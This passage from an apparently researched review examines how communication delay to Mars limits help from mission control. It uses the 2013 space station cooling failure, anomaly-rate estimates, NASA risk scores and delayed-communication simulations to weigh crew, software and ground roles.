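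Their remedy is a relay satellite at one of the points 60 degrees ahead of or behind a planet in its orbit, where gravity keeps a satellite roughly in place. From there it could relay signals between Earth and Mars when the direct path is blocked. Howard and Seibert argue that spacecraft might then need less autonomy. This seems right for slow problems, but McBrayer and colleagues calculate that a relay on Earth's orbit around the Sun would add about five minutes to the one-way delay, so it would not help with urgent ones.

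### When an answer from Earth comes in time

The time to effect is the time between the first sign of a fault and serious harm if nobody acts. Help from Earth is useful only if

2 × one-way delay + thinking time + time to carry out the answer < time to effect.

The one-way delay counts twice because data about the fault has to reach Earth before the answer can travel back. The condition assumes that the spacecraft sends the data at once. If an astronaut has to notice the problem and describe it first, that adds more time.

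Suppose a fault must be fixed within 30 minutes, controllers need 10 minutes to choose a fix, and the crew needs 5 to carry it out. At the Moon, even with a 14-second round trip for signals, the total is just over 15 minutes. With Mars at its closest, the total is 21 minutes, which leaves 9 to spare. With Mars at its farthest, it is 60 minutes. The signal's round trip alone would take 45 minutes, so the answer would arrive too late even if controllers replied instantly.

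In this example, Earth can help as long as the one-way delay is under 7.5 minutes, or a distance of less than about 135 million kilometers. McBrayer and colleagues' crews have delays of at least 15 minutes throughout their time at Mars, so Earth could not help them with this fault.

The calculation allows for one exchange, but controllers often need to see the result of one step before they can suggest the next. The table below keeps the time for thinking and acting at 15 minutes and adds only the signal travel time of further exchanges.

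| Exchanges | Moon, 14-second round trip | Mars at its closest | Mars at its farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 27 minutes | 104 minutes |
| 3 | 16 minutes | 33 minutes | 149 minutes |
| 5 | 16 minutes | 45 minutes | 238 minutes |

When Mars is closest to Earth, a crew near Mars can fit two exchanges with mission control into 30 minutes, but not three. Three exchanges are not many for dealing with a fault. *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) describes how controllers handle a failed computer box on the space station. They collect its logs and look for a cause, then switch it off and on again, and if that does not work they ask the crew to replace it.

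An emergency can require many exchanges between the crew and mission control. During Apollo 13, in 1970, controllers believed that a failing fuel cell had 18 minutes of power left. The crew had to start up the lunar module as a lifeboat and save the navigation data before then, but the normal procedure for transferring the data took about 20 minutes. Houston shortened the procedure while reading it to the crew. In one short stretch of the transcript that Parisi and colleagues reprint, the crew asked or repeated something and got a reply five times. Five such exchanges would take 70 seconds at 14 seconds each, and half an hour for a crew at Mars when it is closest to Earth.

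Parisi and colleagues suspect that a delay of 5 to 14 seconds could have been enough to break down the conversation. There would still have been time to talk, since 18 minutes has room for 77 round trips of 14 seconds. But one capcom was handling three astronauts with different urgent jobs, and with a delay, their questions and the answers would have started to overlap. The timing condition does not capture this confusion, so meeting it is necessary but does not guarantee that the help will work. *Human-in-the-Loop Operations over Time Delay* (Rader, Reagan and colleagues, 2013) reports that communication between crew and ground broke down in simulated emergencies with one-way delays of 5 and 10 minutes.

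Some help is useful only if it arrives within seconds, and even the Moon can be too far away for that. At the end of a moonwalk on Apollo 16, Houston noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness and told the other astronaut to secure them before they caught on something. With a one-way delay of six seconds, the warning would have arrived at least twelve seconds after the camera filmed the straps, which may be too late if the astronaut wearing the harness is already moving.

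### Why controllers will not command on old data

A late command can do more harm than no command. Suppose a cooling pump stops at noon on a ship 20 light-minutes from Earth. Houston sees the failure at 12:20, spends ten minutes on it and sends a restart command, which arrives at 12:50 and is based on data that is 50 minutes old. By then the crew may have restarted the pump themselves, or they may have opened it for repair, in which case the command could injure someone.

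Parisi and colleagues therefore expect that the ground would not send a crewed ship commands "in the blind", meaning without knowing its current state. The worry is that a command would arrive intact but no longer fit the situation, whereas at conjunction NASA worries that the Sun may garble the command.

Controllers send commands to Mars rovers based on old data. This is much safer than doing so with a crewed ship, because a rover can hold still until its instructions arrive and nobody on board can change anything in the meantime. The same approach could work on a crewed ship for equipment the crew agrees to leave alone, or if onboard software first checked that the pump was still in the state the controller assumed. Advice is also safer than a command, because an astronaut can check it against current instrument readings.

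### The argument from delay

Many people who write about Mars missions use these timings to argue that crews will need more autonomy. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some faults cause serious harm before Earth can answer.
2. Mission control handles such faults now.
3. Therefore the ability to handle them must move on board.

Amini, Azari and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, make a more general version of this argument about robotic spacecraft. A spacecraft needs autonomy when sending data to Earth, planning there and sending back commands takes longer than the events those commands have to control. Their example is NASA's Deep Impact mission, which crashed an impactor into a comet about 7 kilometers wide at 10 kilometers per second. Nobody could work out the comet's exact size, shape and orbit in advance, so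 the impactor had to steer itself for the final approach.

Some faults on a crewed ship develop too fast for people on Earth to respond in time. For each spacecraft system, Badger and colleagues estimated how long people have to respond before a problem becomes critical, which they call the time to criticality. It is close to the time to effect, but it is measured with only the human response missing, so designers can lengthen it by adding automatic protection. The study deals with a ship that waits empty in Mars orbit while its crew is on the surface. The table gives some of their estimates for current systems, mostly on the space station, and their targets for the empty ship.

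| System or hazard | Time to criticality today | Target for the empty ship |
|---|---|---|
| Power distribution | Milliseconds | Hours to years |
| Thrusters that turn the ship | Seconds | Hours |
| Fire | Seconds | Hours |
| Hull breach | Seconds | Hours |
| Cabin pressure | Minutes to hours | Hours |
| Cooling loops | Minutes to hours | Hours |
| Water supply | Minutes for a leak, weeks for poor quality | Hours for a leak, months for poor quality |
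| Power generation | Hours to days | Hours to days |

Even at Mars, many faults develop slowly enough for controllers on Earth to help. They could exchange several messages with the crew to work out why the water quality is falling, as long as no blackout intervenes. They could usually handle a fault that must be fixed within a week easily, but if it appeared on the second day of a 13-day blackout, the crew would have to deal with it alone. A blackout therefore rules out help with some slow faults, as well as the fast ones that a long delay already rules out.

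Mission control handles only some of the station's fast faults today. No controller can respond to a fault that becomes critical in milliseconds. Badger and colleagues note that the station already deals with many of its fastest faults automatically, and that fires need an immediate response from the crew. The station also loses contact for short periods, typically under ten minutes, when it is out of view of any relay satellite. Its designers could not safely rely on the ground to handle a fault that becomes critical in five minutes, because it might happen during one of these gaps.

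This leaves a range of faults for which the station can rely on Houston and a Mars ship could not. They are faults that allow the crew at least ten minutes or so to respond, and at most about an hour if one exchange with Earth is enough, or several hours if it takes three or more. These limits are rough, and watching over an astronaut at work is an exception because controllers step in within seconds. The range is still much narrower than everything mission control does, though people sometimes state the conclusion that broadly.

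The 2013 cooling failure on the space station fell partly inside this range. When the pump stopped, a controller immediately began restarting it while others decided which equipment to switch off. Half an hour later they realized that the loop was still too cold. The controllers' first steps kept the station safe while engineers looked for the cause, which took 12 days to find and fix. Parisi and colleagues worked through the same failure with a one-way delay of 20 minutes and concluded that the crew would have to restart the pump and switch off equipment, while Earth could still help with planning and analysis.

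### Buying time

Designers can also move a fault out of the range by lengthening its time to effect. The motors that turn the station's solar arrays toward the Sun get regular updates from its main computers. If those computers failed and the motors stopped, the station would soon be running on its batteries. Engineers therefore designed the motors to keep turning without updates. The arrays slowly drift off target, but people have longer to fix the computers.

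Badger and colleagues suggest similar measures for other systems. A power system could switch off less important equipment when its batteries run low, or connect to another source. It could also detect a loose connection by its unusual current before a short circuit develops. A spacecraft can also put a damaged system into a safe state, shutting down some of its functions to protect more important ones, and wait for instructions. The study's target is for a fault in any system on the empty ship to allow several hours or more for a response. That would leave time for one exchange with Earth, even with Mars at its farthest.

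These measures have limits. A safe state that takes an hour to leave is no use to a ship due to dock in a few minutes, as Badger and colleagues point out, so the time to effect depends on what the ship is doing and on what has failed. Waiting can also delay a mission. Amini and colleagues describe how NASA's Dawn probe, which used a weak but continuous electric engine, lost four days of thrust and reached its first planned orbit around the dwarf planet Ceres 26 days late. One of the two propulsion systems in McBrayer and colleagues' Mars missions also uses low thrust between the planets. The targets are also for a ship with nobody on board. An empty cabin can go without breathable air for weeks, but hours of extra time for the equipment would not help an astronaut in a room full of smoke.

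Controllers can also answer some questions in advance. Flight rules and procedures already serve this purpose, and NASA reported that its teams spent months before the 2023 conjunction preparing to-do lists for the spacecraft at Mars. Controllers could write out the branches of a repair, with one instruction for a valve that opens and another for a valve that sticks, to fit several exchanges into one message. Amini and colleagues accept that advance plans can be enough when events are predictable.

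Procedures can fall short when events do not follow the plan. *From Space to Street* (Vera, 2025), a set of NASA slides, describes response procedures as "one failure deep", which presumably means that each assumes only one thing has gone wrong. The crew or its software also has to diagnose the fault to know which procedure applies, and in 2013 about 30 alarms sounded when the pump stopped. Loading more procedures before launch gives the crew more of mission control's knowledge, but it does not remove the need for that diagnosis.

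### Crew or machine

With these qualifications, the argument from delay supports only the narrower conclusion that a Mars ship needs its own way to handle faults that develop too fast for Earth to help, that designers cannot slow down enough, and that nobody has planned for. The delay doesn't determine whether the crew or a machine should handle them, since both are on the ship.

Parisi and colleagues conclude that the crew has to take over. Watson, Johnson and Trevino, in *System Engineering of Autonomous Space Vehicles*, start from the same delay but conclude that the ship's software should take over instead. They want urgent situations handled on board from 2 light-minutes away and fully autonomous systems beyond 5 light-minutes, with the crew directly involved only when the mission or lives are at risk. Their response times are 5 minutes for a ship 2 light-minutes away and 41 minutes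 for one 20 light-minutes away, which leaves mission control only about one minute to decide what to do. If mission control were given a more realistic amount of time, the ship would have to handle urgent problems even closer to Earth.

The disagreement comes from the size and skills of the crew, which the communication delay does not affect. Watson and colleagues think that a few astronauts cannot manage such a large and complicated ship. Parisi and colleagues partly support this view, describing the 2013 failure as an overwhelming amount of work for a crew of four. But they also say that no set procedure can resolve a new fault of this kind, and that it takes creativity and an understanding of how the systems affect each other. Watson and colleagues admit that data on fully autonomous spacecraft is limited and that experiments have had mixed results. Software therefore has the stronger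 case when designers can foresee the fault and a response has to come within seconds, and the crew has the stronger case when nobody knows what is wrong and there are minutes to spare.

Vera's slides combine the two. Onboard systems would automate as much as they safely can, the crew would act as extra sensors and flexible problem solvers, and teams on Earth would manage everything that is not urgent.

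Software has to handle faults when nobody is on board. Badger and colleagues assume that the crew on the surface could command the empty ship with the same tools as controllers on Earth. This would almost remove the delay but leave gaps in contact. McBrayer and colleagues considered a ship in an elongated orbit that takes five Martian days, and found that it would be out of sight of a northern landing site for nearly 17 hours at a time. Unless relay satellites filled those gaps, the ship would need to survive most faults by itself for longer than the "several hours" that Badger and colleagues set as a minimum.

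## Failures nobody planned for

An anomaly is hardest for a small crew when it is unanticipated, urgent and of unknown cause. *Safe Human Expeditions Beyond Low Earth Orbit (LEO)* (Valinia, Allen and colleagues, 2022), a NASA study of the dangers of flying people to Mars, explains these terms: an unanticipated anomaly has no written procedure, an urgent one leaves little time before it takes effect, and one of unknown cause requires someone to find the cause before choosing a fix.

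A failure is much easier to handle if any one of these features is missing. If engineers foresaw it, the crew can follow a procedure. If the cause is plain, they can start a repair. If there is enough time, mission control can do most of the thinking, even from 20 light-minutes away.

Stored procedures cannot cover failures nobody planned for, because a procedure works only if someone foresaw the problem and the crew can recognize it. Writing more procedures does not fully solve this, because failures can happen together. Suppose a ship has 1,000 parts that can fail. Engineers could write 1,000 procedures for single failures, but there are 499,500 possible pairs. Most pairs would not matter, since a broken lamp, for example, has no effect on a broken pump, but engineers would still have to work out which ones do.

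Engineers sometimes have the information to predict a failure but still miss it. Valinia and colleagues report that the Space Shuttle program kept its problem reports in about 50 separate systems, each with its own terms, so nobody could see patterns across them. Better records would therefore help engineers anticipate some of these failures.

### The cooling failure of December 2013

The space station gets rid of its heat through two ammonia loops, A and B, outside the cabin. Inside, water collects heat from the equipment and passes it to the ammonia in heat exchangers. The ammonia then carries the heat to radiators, which release it into space. A valve in each loop's pump module controls the temperature by letting some of the ammonia bypass the radiators.

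On December 11, 2013, the ammonia in Loop A became too cold, and protective software on the station shut the loop down. This was the right response to the cold, but the equipment that the loop cooled could now overheat.

The controller in charge of cooling began work as soon as the alarms sounded. Mission control told the crew it was handling the failure and they should carry on with their day. Within minutes controllers started the procedure for restarting the pump, which they had to complete in the first few hours. Others decided which systems to switch to backup cooling and which to turn off, using documents on how much heat each could stand.

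The pump restarted, but half an hour into the failure the loop was still too cold. Controllers had commanded the valve to make all the ammonia bypass the radiators, but the valve was stuck. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2013) records that controllers moved the heat from the American laboratory, the airlock and one other module to Loop B. They could not do this for Harmony, the module that connects to the European and Japanese laboratories, because it was not designed to run on one loop. Controllers began switching off equipment in all three modules.

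Controllers also kept Loop A partly in use. Cold ammonia could freeze the water in the heat exchangers, so they stopped the flow to the exchangers, Spaceflight Now reported. The pump continued to cool equipment outside the cabin. Around noon Eastern time, capcom Lucia McCullough told the crew that the loop was running but very cold, according to collectSPACE. Controllers did not expect it to get warm enough to use inside again. Engineers in the Mission Evaluation Room reviewed the valve's history and manufacturing records, which existed only on the ground. The crew helped switch off some equipment at the end of their working day.

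According to Borenstein (2013), a NASA spokesman said the crew was never at risk. That seems fair for a crew with Houston working on the problem, but until the repair, a failure in Loop B would have left the station with no cooling.

Over the next several days, controllers tried one workaround after another by remote command. None was good enough, so Rick Mastracchio and Mike Hopkins went outside to replace the pump module. The pump still worked, but the faulty valve was inside the 780-pound module, so they swapped the whole module for one of three spares stored outside the station. After their second spacewalk, NASA expected the loop to be fully back in service on Christmas Day, according to CBS News' *Realtime coverage of U.S. EVA-25*.

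### The same failure on the way to Mars

Parisi and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center in California rebuilt the timeline of this failure from meeting records and public accounts, then moved it to a ship with a crew of four and a one-way communication delay of 20 minutes. The crew would wait at least 40 minutes for a reply from Earth.

The crew would first have to trace the alarms to one stopped pump. More than 30 would sound in the first half hour, from several systems. The astronauts would also have to check the temperature of everything on the loop, because a critical system could overheat and fail before mission control had heard about the problem.

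The ship's four crew members would need to begin restarting the pump almost immediately. Parisi and colleagues assign two people to this, one to carry out the procedure and one to check it, as controllers do in Houston. The other two would decide what to switch off and what to move to backup cooling. That would leave nobody to prepare for whichever failure would be most dangerous next, as the rest of mission control did in 2013.

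When a step in a station procedure depends on a condition, crews often stop and ask the ground how to proceed. If the Mars crew did this even once during the restart, they would lose at least 40 minutes.

Next the crew would have to notice that the valve was jammed. Its commanded position would be "full bypass" while the ammonia kept getting colder. Parisi and colleagues warn that a crew that trusted the command could believe the loop was safe while it carried fluid cold enough to freeze a heat exchanger and cause a disastrous ammonia leak. Controllers, who work on this system every day, took about half an hour to see that the loop was not warming up.

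Equipment would then overheat if the crew left the pump off, but the heat exchangers might freeze if they ran it. The solution in 2013 was to keep the pump running and cut the exchangers off from it. To think of that, the crew would have to understand how the loop works, because switching the pump on or off would not solve the problem.

The valve's manufacturing records would still be on Earth unless NASA had loaded them before launch. Not having them on board might matter less than Parisi and colleagues suggest, because engineers used the records in an investigation that took days, and a 40-minute delay would add little to that time. The crew would need the records sooner if they could not tell a jammed valve from a faulty sensor.

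The repair would come last, and the crew would have to do it without anyone on Earth following live. With two astronauts outside, only two would remain to guide them and run the ship.

This timeline is a thought experiment that optimistically assumes the crew gets everything right. Valinia and colleagues include it in their study, and the flight controllers they interviewed, one of whom had worked on the real failure, found it plausible. But Parisi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that researchers still needed to simulate it with a realistic delay. The timeline also assumes a ship much like the station. Engineers now know about this failure, so they could write a procedure for it or build a ship in which every module can run on either loop. The timeline is therefore better evidence of the kind of work a crew would face than of what will break.

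Losing resupply can also make a slow failure urgent. In 2010 the station's oxygen generator shut down after a fault in one unit. Ground teams took two days to decide to replace the unit with a spare already on board, and the crew could rely on backup oxygen that a later ship would top up. On the way to Mars no ship could top up that oxygen, so Valinia and colleagues expect the crew would have to prepare the repair faster.

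### How often it happens

The 2013 failure was one of many. In *Human-Systems Integration Needs Analysis for On-board Anomaly Resolution During Earth Independent Operations*, Panontin, Parisi and colleagues (2021) found 67 high-priority items from 2002 to 2019 in the station's log of problems for investigation. They traced 35 of them to malfunctions in station systems such as power, cooling and life support.

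Later reports use the count of 33 and give an average of 1.7 a year, which is consistent with a 19-year period starting in 2001. Starting in 2002 or using the count of 35 would raise the average to at most 1.9, so the discrepancy makes little difference.

More importantly, these anomalies became less frequent. The station had three to four a year in its first six years, or 18 to 24 of the 33. That leaves 9 to 15 for the following 13 years, or roughly 0.7 to 1.2 a year. Engineers call the early period "burn-in", when defects in new equipment appear.

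Apollo's record is worse. Its 11 crewed flights had 362 anomalies, 35 of them urgent and significant, or about three per flight. Buckland, Parisi and colleagues report in *NASA's Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture* that on 10 of the 11 flights the crew relied heavily on mission control's expertise to deal with such a problem. When Apollo 14 had trouble docking, crew and ground exchanged 154 messages in an hour and 44 minutes, about one every 40 seconds.

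The table applies the station's rates to a Mars mission of two and a half years. The last column gives the chance of at least one anomaly. If anomalies occur independently and at a steady rate, that chance is 1 − e^(−n), where n is the expected number.

| Rate taken from | Urgent anomalies a year | Expected in 2.5 years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| The station's later years | 0.7 to 1.2 | 1.75 to 3 | 83% to 95% |
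| The station's average | 1.7 | 4.25 | 99% |
| The station's first six years | 3 to 4 | 7.5 to 10 | Over 99.9% |

At the average rate, the chance of such a problem during a six-month trip to Mars is 57%. This agrees with Valinia and colleagues' estimate of more than 50%, which they consider conservative.

They think the highest rate could apply, because a mission of two to three years would fall entirely within burn-in. A Mars ship might have fewer anomalies than the station, which is far larger and was still under construction in its early years. But Apollo's record is a reason to expect more. No Apollo flight lasted much longer than 12 days, so the program had an urgent problem at least every four days or so. At that rate a Mars crew would have more than 200. Nobody predicts that many, and Apollo's flights packed launches, dockings and landings into a few days, but a Mars mission would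 include all of these too.

The largest uncertainty is how soon the "urgent" problems required action. A problem that needed urgent diagnosis in Houston did not necessarily leave less than an hour to act, and the published counts do not show how soon each of the 33 would have had an effect. If Earth could answer in time for three out of four urgent problems, a Mars crew would face about one alone instead of four. Valinia and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes some anomalies will cause harm within 40 to 50 minutes, or will develop in a way that makes delayed help difficult. They also cannot say how often a crew would fail to resolve an anomaly, and their curve for unresolved anomalies is only "notional".

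### How NASA rates the risk

NASA calls this danger the Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations risk. NASA's *Risk of Adverse Mission Outcomes Due to Earth Independent Human-Systems Operations* (2025) describes it as the possibility that a crew without today's ground support will be unable to respond adequately to unanticipated critical malfunctions or carry out procedures on which safety depends. Older documents use the name found in the title of the evidence report by Gore, Vera and colleagues (2021), *Risk of Inadequate Human-System Integration Architecture*.

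The agency's Human System Risk Board tracks about 30 risks to astronauts. Buckland and colleagues write that 29 of them can impair how astronauts themselves function, while this one is essentially the risk that the crew cannot keep the ship running. The board scores each risk's likelihood and consequence from 1 to 5, and the table gives the scores for this one from Buckland and colleagues' 2022 slides.

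| Mission | Likelihood | Consequence | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, up to a year | 5 | 2 | Accepted |
| Lunar orbit, up to a year | 5 | 2 | Requires mitigation or refined standards |
| Lunar orbit and surface, up to a year | 5 | 3 | Requires mitigation |
| Mars, preparatory mission of under a year | 5 | 4 | Requires mitigation |
| Mars, 730 to 1,224 days | 5 | 5 | Requires mitigation |

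The likelihood score is 5 for every mission, including those to the space station, and only the consequence varies. The board expects serious malfunctions on every mission and sees mission control, spare parts and a way home as what keeps them from killing anyone. It rates the risk "red", or high, for the lunar surface and Mars.

Good evidence supports the likelihood score. Buckland and colleagues put the rate of malfunctions and errors above 10% even for missions shorter than 30 days. The station's average works out to about 13% over 30 days, and Apollo's rate was much higher.

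The consequence scores have weaker support. The research team watched engineers investigate real anomalies on the station, interviewed astronauts and controllers, read logs, and considered how past failures would unfold on a Mars flight. These methods are sensible, but no crew has ever had to handle such a failure beyond the reach of timely help, so the step from 2 to 5 relies on expert judgment. Much of the work also comes from one group at Ames. Valinia and colleagues, whose study included members of that group, concluded that NASA "has not adequately characterized the magnitude" of the risk.

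### Four people and eighty experts

Mission control's main advantage over a crew is that its experts cover more systems. Valinia and colleagues estimate that four astronauts would have about 91 years of relevant work experience, based on those NASA could assign to flights in 2021. That is nearly 23 years each, about three times as much as the average expert on the ground, but each ground expert has spent their years on a single system. A NASA training expert quoted by Buckland and colleagues similarly says that four people with 25 years each at four consoles cannot replace ten people with ten years each at ten consoles, although both groups have 100 years in total.

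Controllers need about two years to qualify as operators and longer to become specialists, and they use their knowledge every day. Astronauts spend two years as candidates and about two more preparing for a flight. Valinia and colleagues list 19 subjects astronauts must cover, from orbital mechanics to photography, and some of that knowledge fades before they need it. According to NASA's *Risk of Inadequate Systems Operations Support*, astronauts average 300 hours in simulators before launch, which is less than eight weeks of full-time work.

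Station crews also get little practice at reading the station's data. The station has more than 300,000 sensor readings. About 30,000 go to the ground every ten seconds, and controllers fetch others when they need them. Buckland and colleagues report that crews typically do not have access to the data controllers monitor, because they are not expected to monitor it. They do not have access to the engineering databases either. A Mars crew would have all the readings on board, but would need the records and the skill to interpret them.

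Valinia and colleagues calculate that controllers spend about 1,440 hours a day watching data, while four astronauts have only 64 waking hours a day between them. They get 1,440 by multiplying 60 controllers by 24 hours, but they count those 60 over a whole day, which suggests that each works only one shift. With nine-hour shifts, the total would be 540 hours. That is still more than eight times what the crew could do, even if they spent no time exploring Mars.

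In their more useful single-shift comparison, each astronaut would have to do the monitoring and urgent response of 8 people on an ordinary day and 21 during an anomaly. This is an upper limit on what the crew has to replace, because some of the ground team's work in an anomaly can wait for a delayed answer.

There is little experience elsewhere to draw on. Valinia and colleagues found no case of a small group that depended on complicated equipment for years without live engineering support. They point out that submarines go without communication for long periods, but with 50 to 100 people who have the relevant skills. Everest teams are small and have little expertise, but their expeditions are short.

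### Simpler ships, more spares, better training

Designers could try to reduce the need for expertise instead of supplying it. In their slides, Buckland and colleagues list more reliable engineering and better training among four "erroneous assumptions" about how to solve the problem. But on the same slide they call for advances in all four areas, so the disagreement is about how much each one can achieve.

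A simpler ship has fewer parts that can interact in unexpected ways, and flying a ship exposes defects that nobody had thought of, as the station's first six years did. Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023) therefore go too far in *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars* when they argue that better reliability and robustness deal only with failures that engineers already know about. If NASA ran the Mars ship near Earth until burn-in was over, the expected number of urgent anomalies in two and a half years might fall from 7.5–10 to 1.75–3. This would take several years and cause some wear on the equipment, and a lander would be harder to test this way.

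It is also hard to keep a ship simple when it has to keep people alive for years, and some measures that would protect the crew's health make it harder still. A faster trip would reduce exposure to radiation and weightlessness, and a 400-day mission would have about two urgent anomalies instead of four at the station's average rate. But a faster trip may need new engines, which would go through their own burn-in period.

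No plausible improvement would eliminate urgent anomalies. To bring the chance of one on a two-and-a-half-year mission below 10%, engineers would have to cut the rate to about one every 24 years, roughly a fortieth of the space station's average.

Spares can replace some expertise. In 2013 nobody had to repair the valve, because the crew could replace the entire pump module. The crew still has to know which unit to replace, and whole units are heavy. The station's three spare pump modules together weigh more than a ton. Carrying smaller parts would save weight, but astronauts would then have to open the unit, find the broken piece and fit a new one. They would need more skill to do this, unless designers made the equipment much easier to take apart and test, as Valinia and colleagues recommend.

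Backup systems may do more, because they can keep the crew safe before anyone knows the cause. If Harmony had been able to run on Loop B alone, controllers could have kept it cool without diagnosing the valve. A third loop would have left the station with a backup during the repair. But backups also add parts that can fail, and a single cause can disable several backups at once.

Training cannot turn four people into 80 specialists, and Valinia and colleagues are right to reject that as a goal. In the Mars version of the cooling failure, the crew only has to keep the ship safe for the first few hours, after which Earth can help find the cause and plan the repair. Valinia and colleagues also expect the crew to learn more about their ship with each anomaly they handle.

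Even so, the restart procedure alone would not have kept the ship safe. The crew also had to notice that the valve was not doing what it was commanded to do, and understand why neither running nor stopping the pump was enough. To train for this, crews would have to practice diagnosing faults without being told the cause or getting help from Earth.

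## How crew and ground work together across a delay

A Mars crew would have to handle its most urgent faults alone, but it would do much of its daily work with controllers on Earth whose answers arrive late. Researchers test how well this works by running simulated missions and delaying every message between crew and controllers by a set time. Crews have finished nearly all their routine work in most of these tests, but they have done worse when something went wrong.

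### NASA's two-hour test

In May and June 2012, Frank and colleagues ran NASA's Autonomous Mission Operations test in the Deep Space Habitat, a mock spacecraft at Johnson Space Center. Four crews of four took turns inside. Each commander was an astronaut who had flown in space, and the other three were experienced trainers and flight controllers. Eight controllers supported them from the mission control building. Unlike earlier simulations with a delay, this one included failures of the spacecraft's own systems.

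Each run lasted two hours and covered 12 scheduled activities on a quiet day during the flight home from an asteroid. The crew changed air filters, tested the soil in which they grew vegetables and looked for a missing canister. Some jobs required help from the ground. For example, the crew had heard grinding from their exercise machine, so they had to take it apart, send photographs to Earth and wait for permission before anyone could use it.

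Some runs went to plan, and in others the supervisors caused two failures. Half an hour into the run, a valve in the water system stuck fully open. Forty-five minutes later, a power converter shut off while its switch still showed "on", because the supervisors had moved the converter to a different outlet beforehand. Neither cause was obvious, so someone had to run checks to find it. In the medical runs, a crew member acted out a urinary illness for the crew's medical officer to diagnose.

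The one-way delay was either 50 seconds, which suits a flight to a nearby asteroid, or 300 seconds, which falls within the range for Mars. At each delay the team ran five scenarios with tools like those on the space station, then repeated them with improved tools, for a total of 20 runs. They also tried delays of 1.2 and 5 seconds, but left them out of the analysis because they could not separate the effects of delay and practice. The test therefore compares a short delay with a longer one, and cannot show how much a team loses when it goes from live conversation to a delayed one.

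Crews finished an average of one fewer activity, about 8% of the timeline, with a 300-second delay than with a 50-second delay. The improved tools made no clear difference to the number of activities finished.

The delay had a clearer effect on how hard people felt they were working. After each run, participants rated their workload from 1 to 10 on the Bedford scale, which is based on how much attention they had to spare. Ratings up to 3 are satisfactory, and ratings from 4 to 6 mean the workload should be reduced. With today's tools, the crews' average rose from 3.25 with a 50-second delay to 4.1 with a 300-second delay. With the improved tools, the average fell slightly, but the drop was small enough to be due to chance.

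Half of the eight controllers had so little to do that Frank and colleagues analyzed workload ratings from only the four busiest. These four rated their workload higher at the longer delay with both sets of tools, and lower with the improved tools than with today's, but both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

The participants' comments suggest that the extra work came from waiting for answers. The crew started other tasks in the meantime, so they often had several half-finished jobs and lost their place in the procedures. One crew member began writing down the details of each message to Earth, because a request to repeat it could come minutes later, when the details had been forgotten.

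Frank and colleagues think that the crews kept up their output by trying harder. Participants rated the realism of the test at 3.1 out of 5 and repeatedly pointed out that the habitat's systems were much simpler than a real spacecraft's. On a harder flight, they would have had less attention to spare, and the delay would have reduced how much they got done. Frank and colleagues therefore conclude that the test underestimates the effect of delay, especially in emergencies.

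Another explanation is that most of the 12 activities did not depend on an answer from Earth, so the crew could do other work during a ten-minute wait. The same would be true on a quiet day of a real flight. In that case, the small loss is a fair estimate for routine days but a poor guide to emergencies. The published average also combines normal, medical and failure runs, and Frank and colleagues left the comparison between them for later work.

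### What the improved tools did

The table shows what changed between the two sets of runs.

| Job | Today's tools | Improved tools |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to Earth | Voice only | Voice and text messages |
| Following a procedure | A static document | An electronic procedure that marks the current step |
| Showing controllers the crew's progress | The crew reports by voice | Controllers see the crew's procedure display, after the delay |
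| Handling a fault | An alarm when a reading leaves its normal range | Software also suggests the failed part and a procedure |

Text messages helped because they stay on the screen, so the crew could concentrate on their work and look back at the advice when they needed it. Someone has to listen to a voice message as it arrives, and at a 300-second delay, anyone who misses part of it must wait ten minutes for a repeat. Frank and colleagues suspected that people would often not bother to ask for one. Only the crew could start a text exchange with the ground, and only about non-urgent matters. Texts made up about 11% of communication at a 50-second delay and 13% at 300 seconds. Total communication also fell, so texting did more than replace speech.

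The electronic procedures ran in a program called WebPD. A bar on the screen marked the step the crew had reached, the readings needed for that step appeared beside it, and the crew could send commands to the equipment from the same display. Controllers saw the display too, so they could follow the work without interrupting it. One wrote, "I didn't have to ask them about activities." With a 300-second delay, what controllers saw was five minutes old, but it showed exactly which step the crew had been on.

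The diagnostic software contained a model of how the parts of the electrical system connect, so when a reading was wrong, it could list the upstream parts that might have caused it. It then compared this list with the results of other checks. For instance, a part was probably fine if it fed several healthy components and suspect if it fed only dead ones. If more than one possible cause remained, the software showed them all. It then recommended a procedure, which appeared in WebPD. One crew member reported finishing the recommended procedure before the ground's confirmation of it arrived.

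These tools helped the crew more than the controllers. Controllers now had to monitor text windows as well as voice channels, and seeing every step of a procedure gave them more to check. People who rated their workload higher also tended to say it was harder to coordinate with the other team. The correlation between the two ratings, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.51 for the controllers with either set of tools, but for the crew it fell from 0.43 to 0.29 with the improved tools. The crew's workload depended less on their dealings with the ground, as one would expect if they were working more independently.

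The order of the runs weakens the comparison, because each crew had already practiced the same type of scenario, at the same delay, with today's tools before using the improved ones. But practice alone should have reduced workload at both delays, and Frank and colleagues found no significant reduction overall. Instead, a longer delay no longer made the crew's work harder with the improved tools, which is better evidence that the tools helped. The effect cannot be traced to any one tool because the crews received all of them at once.

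### A delay on the space station

Participants in the 2012 test complained that their spacecraft was too simple. *Communication Delays Impact Behavior and Performance Aboard the International Space Station* (Kintz and Palinkas, 2016) describes an experiment with a more complex spacecraft, the space station. Three astronauts and 18 people on the ground worked on ten tasks, six with normal communication and four with a one-way delay of 50 seconds.

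The station's managers limited what the researchers could do. Palinkas, Chou and colleagues set out an earlier plan in *Assessing the Impact of Communication Delay on Behavioral Health and Performance*, with 16 tasks, half of them delayed. NASA's mission operations staff chose 50 seconds as a delay that would not endanger the station, and they worried about dangerous tasks for which the crew might need quick help. The four delayed tasks were weekly cleaning, spacesuit maintenance, loading trash into a cargo ship and replacing broken research equipment. The experiment delayed voice, text and video, but controllers still received the station's own data live, which they would not on a flight to Mars.

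The crew completed all ten tasks without serious harm to the station or anyone's health. Participants rated the crew's well-being and communication quality significantly lower on the delayed tasks, and linked the delay to stress and frustration. Karasinski, Landon and colleagues (2025) summarize these measurements, which appeared in a separate paper, in *Assessment of the State of Communication Delay Research*.

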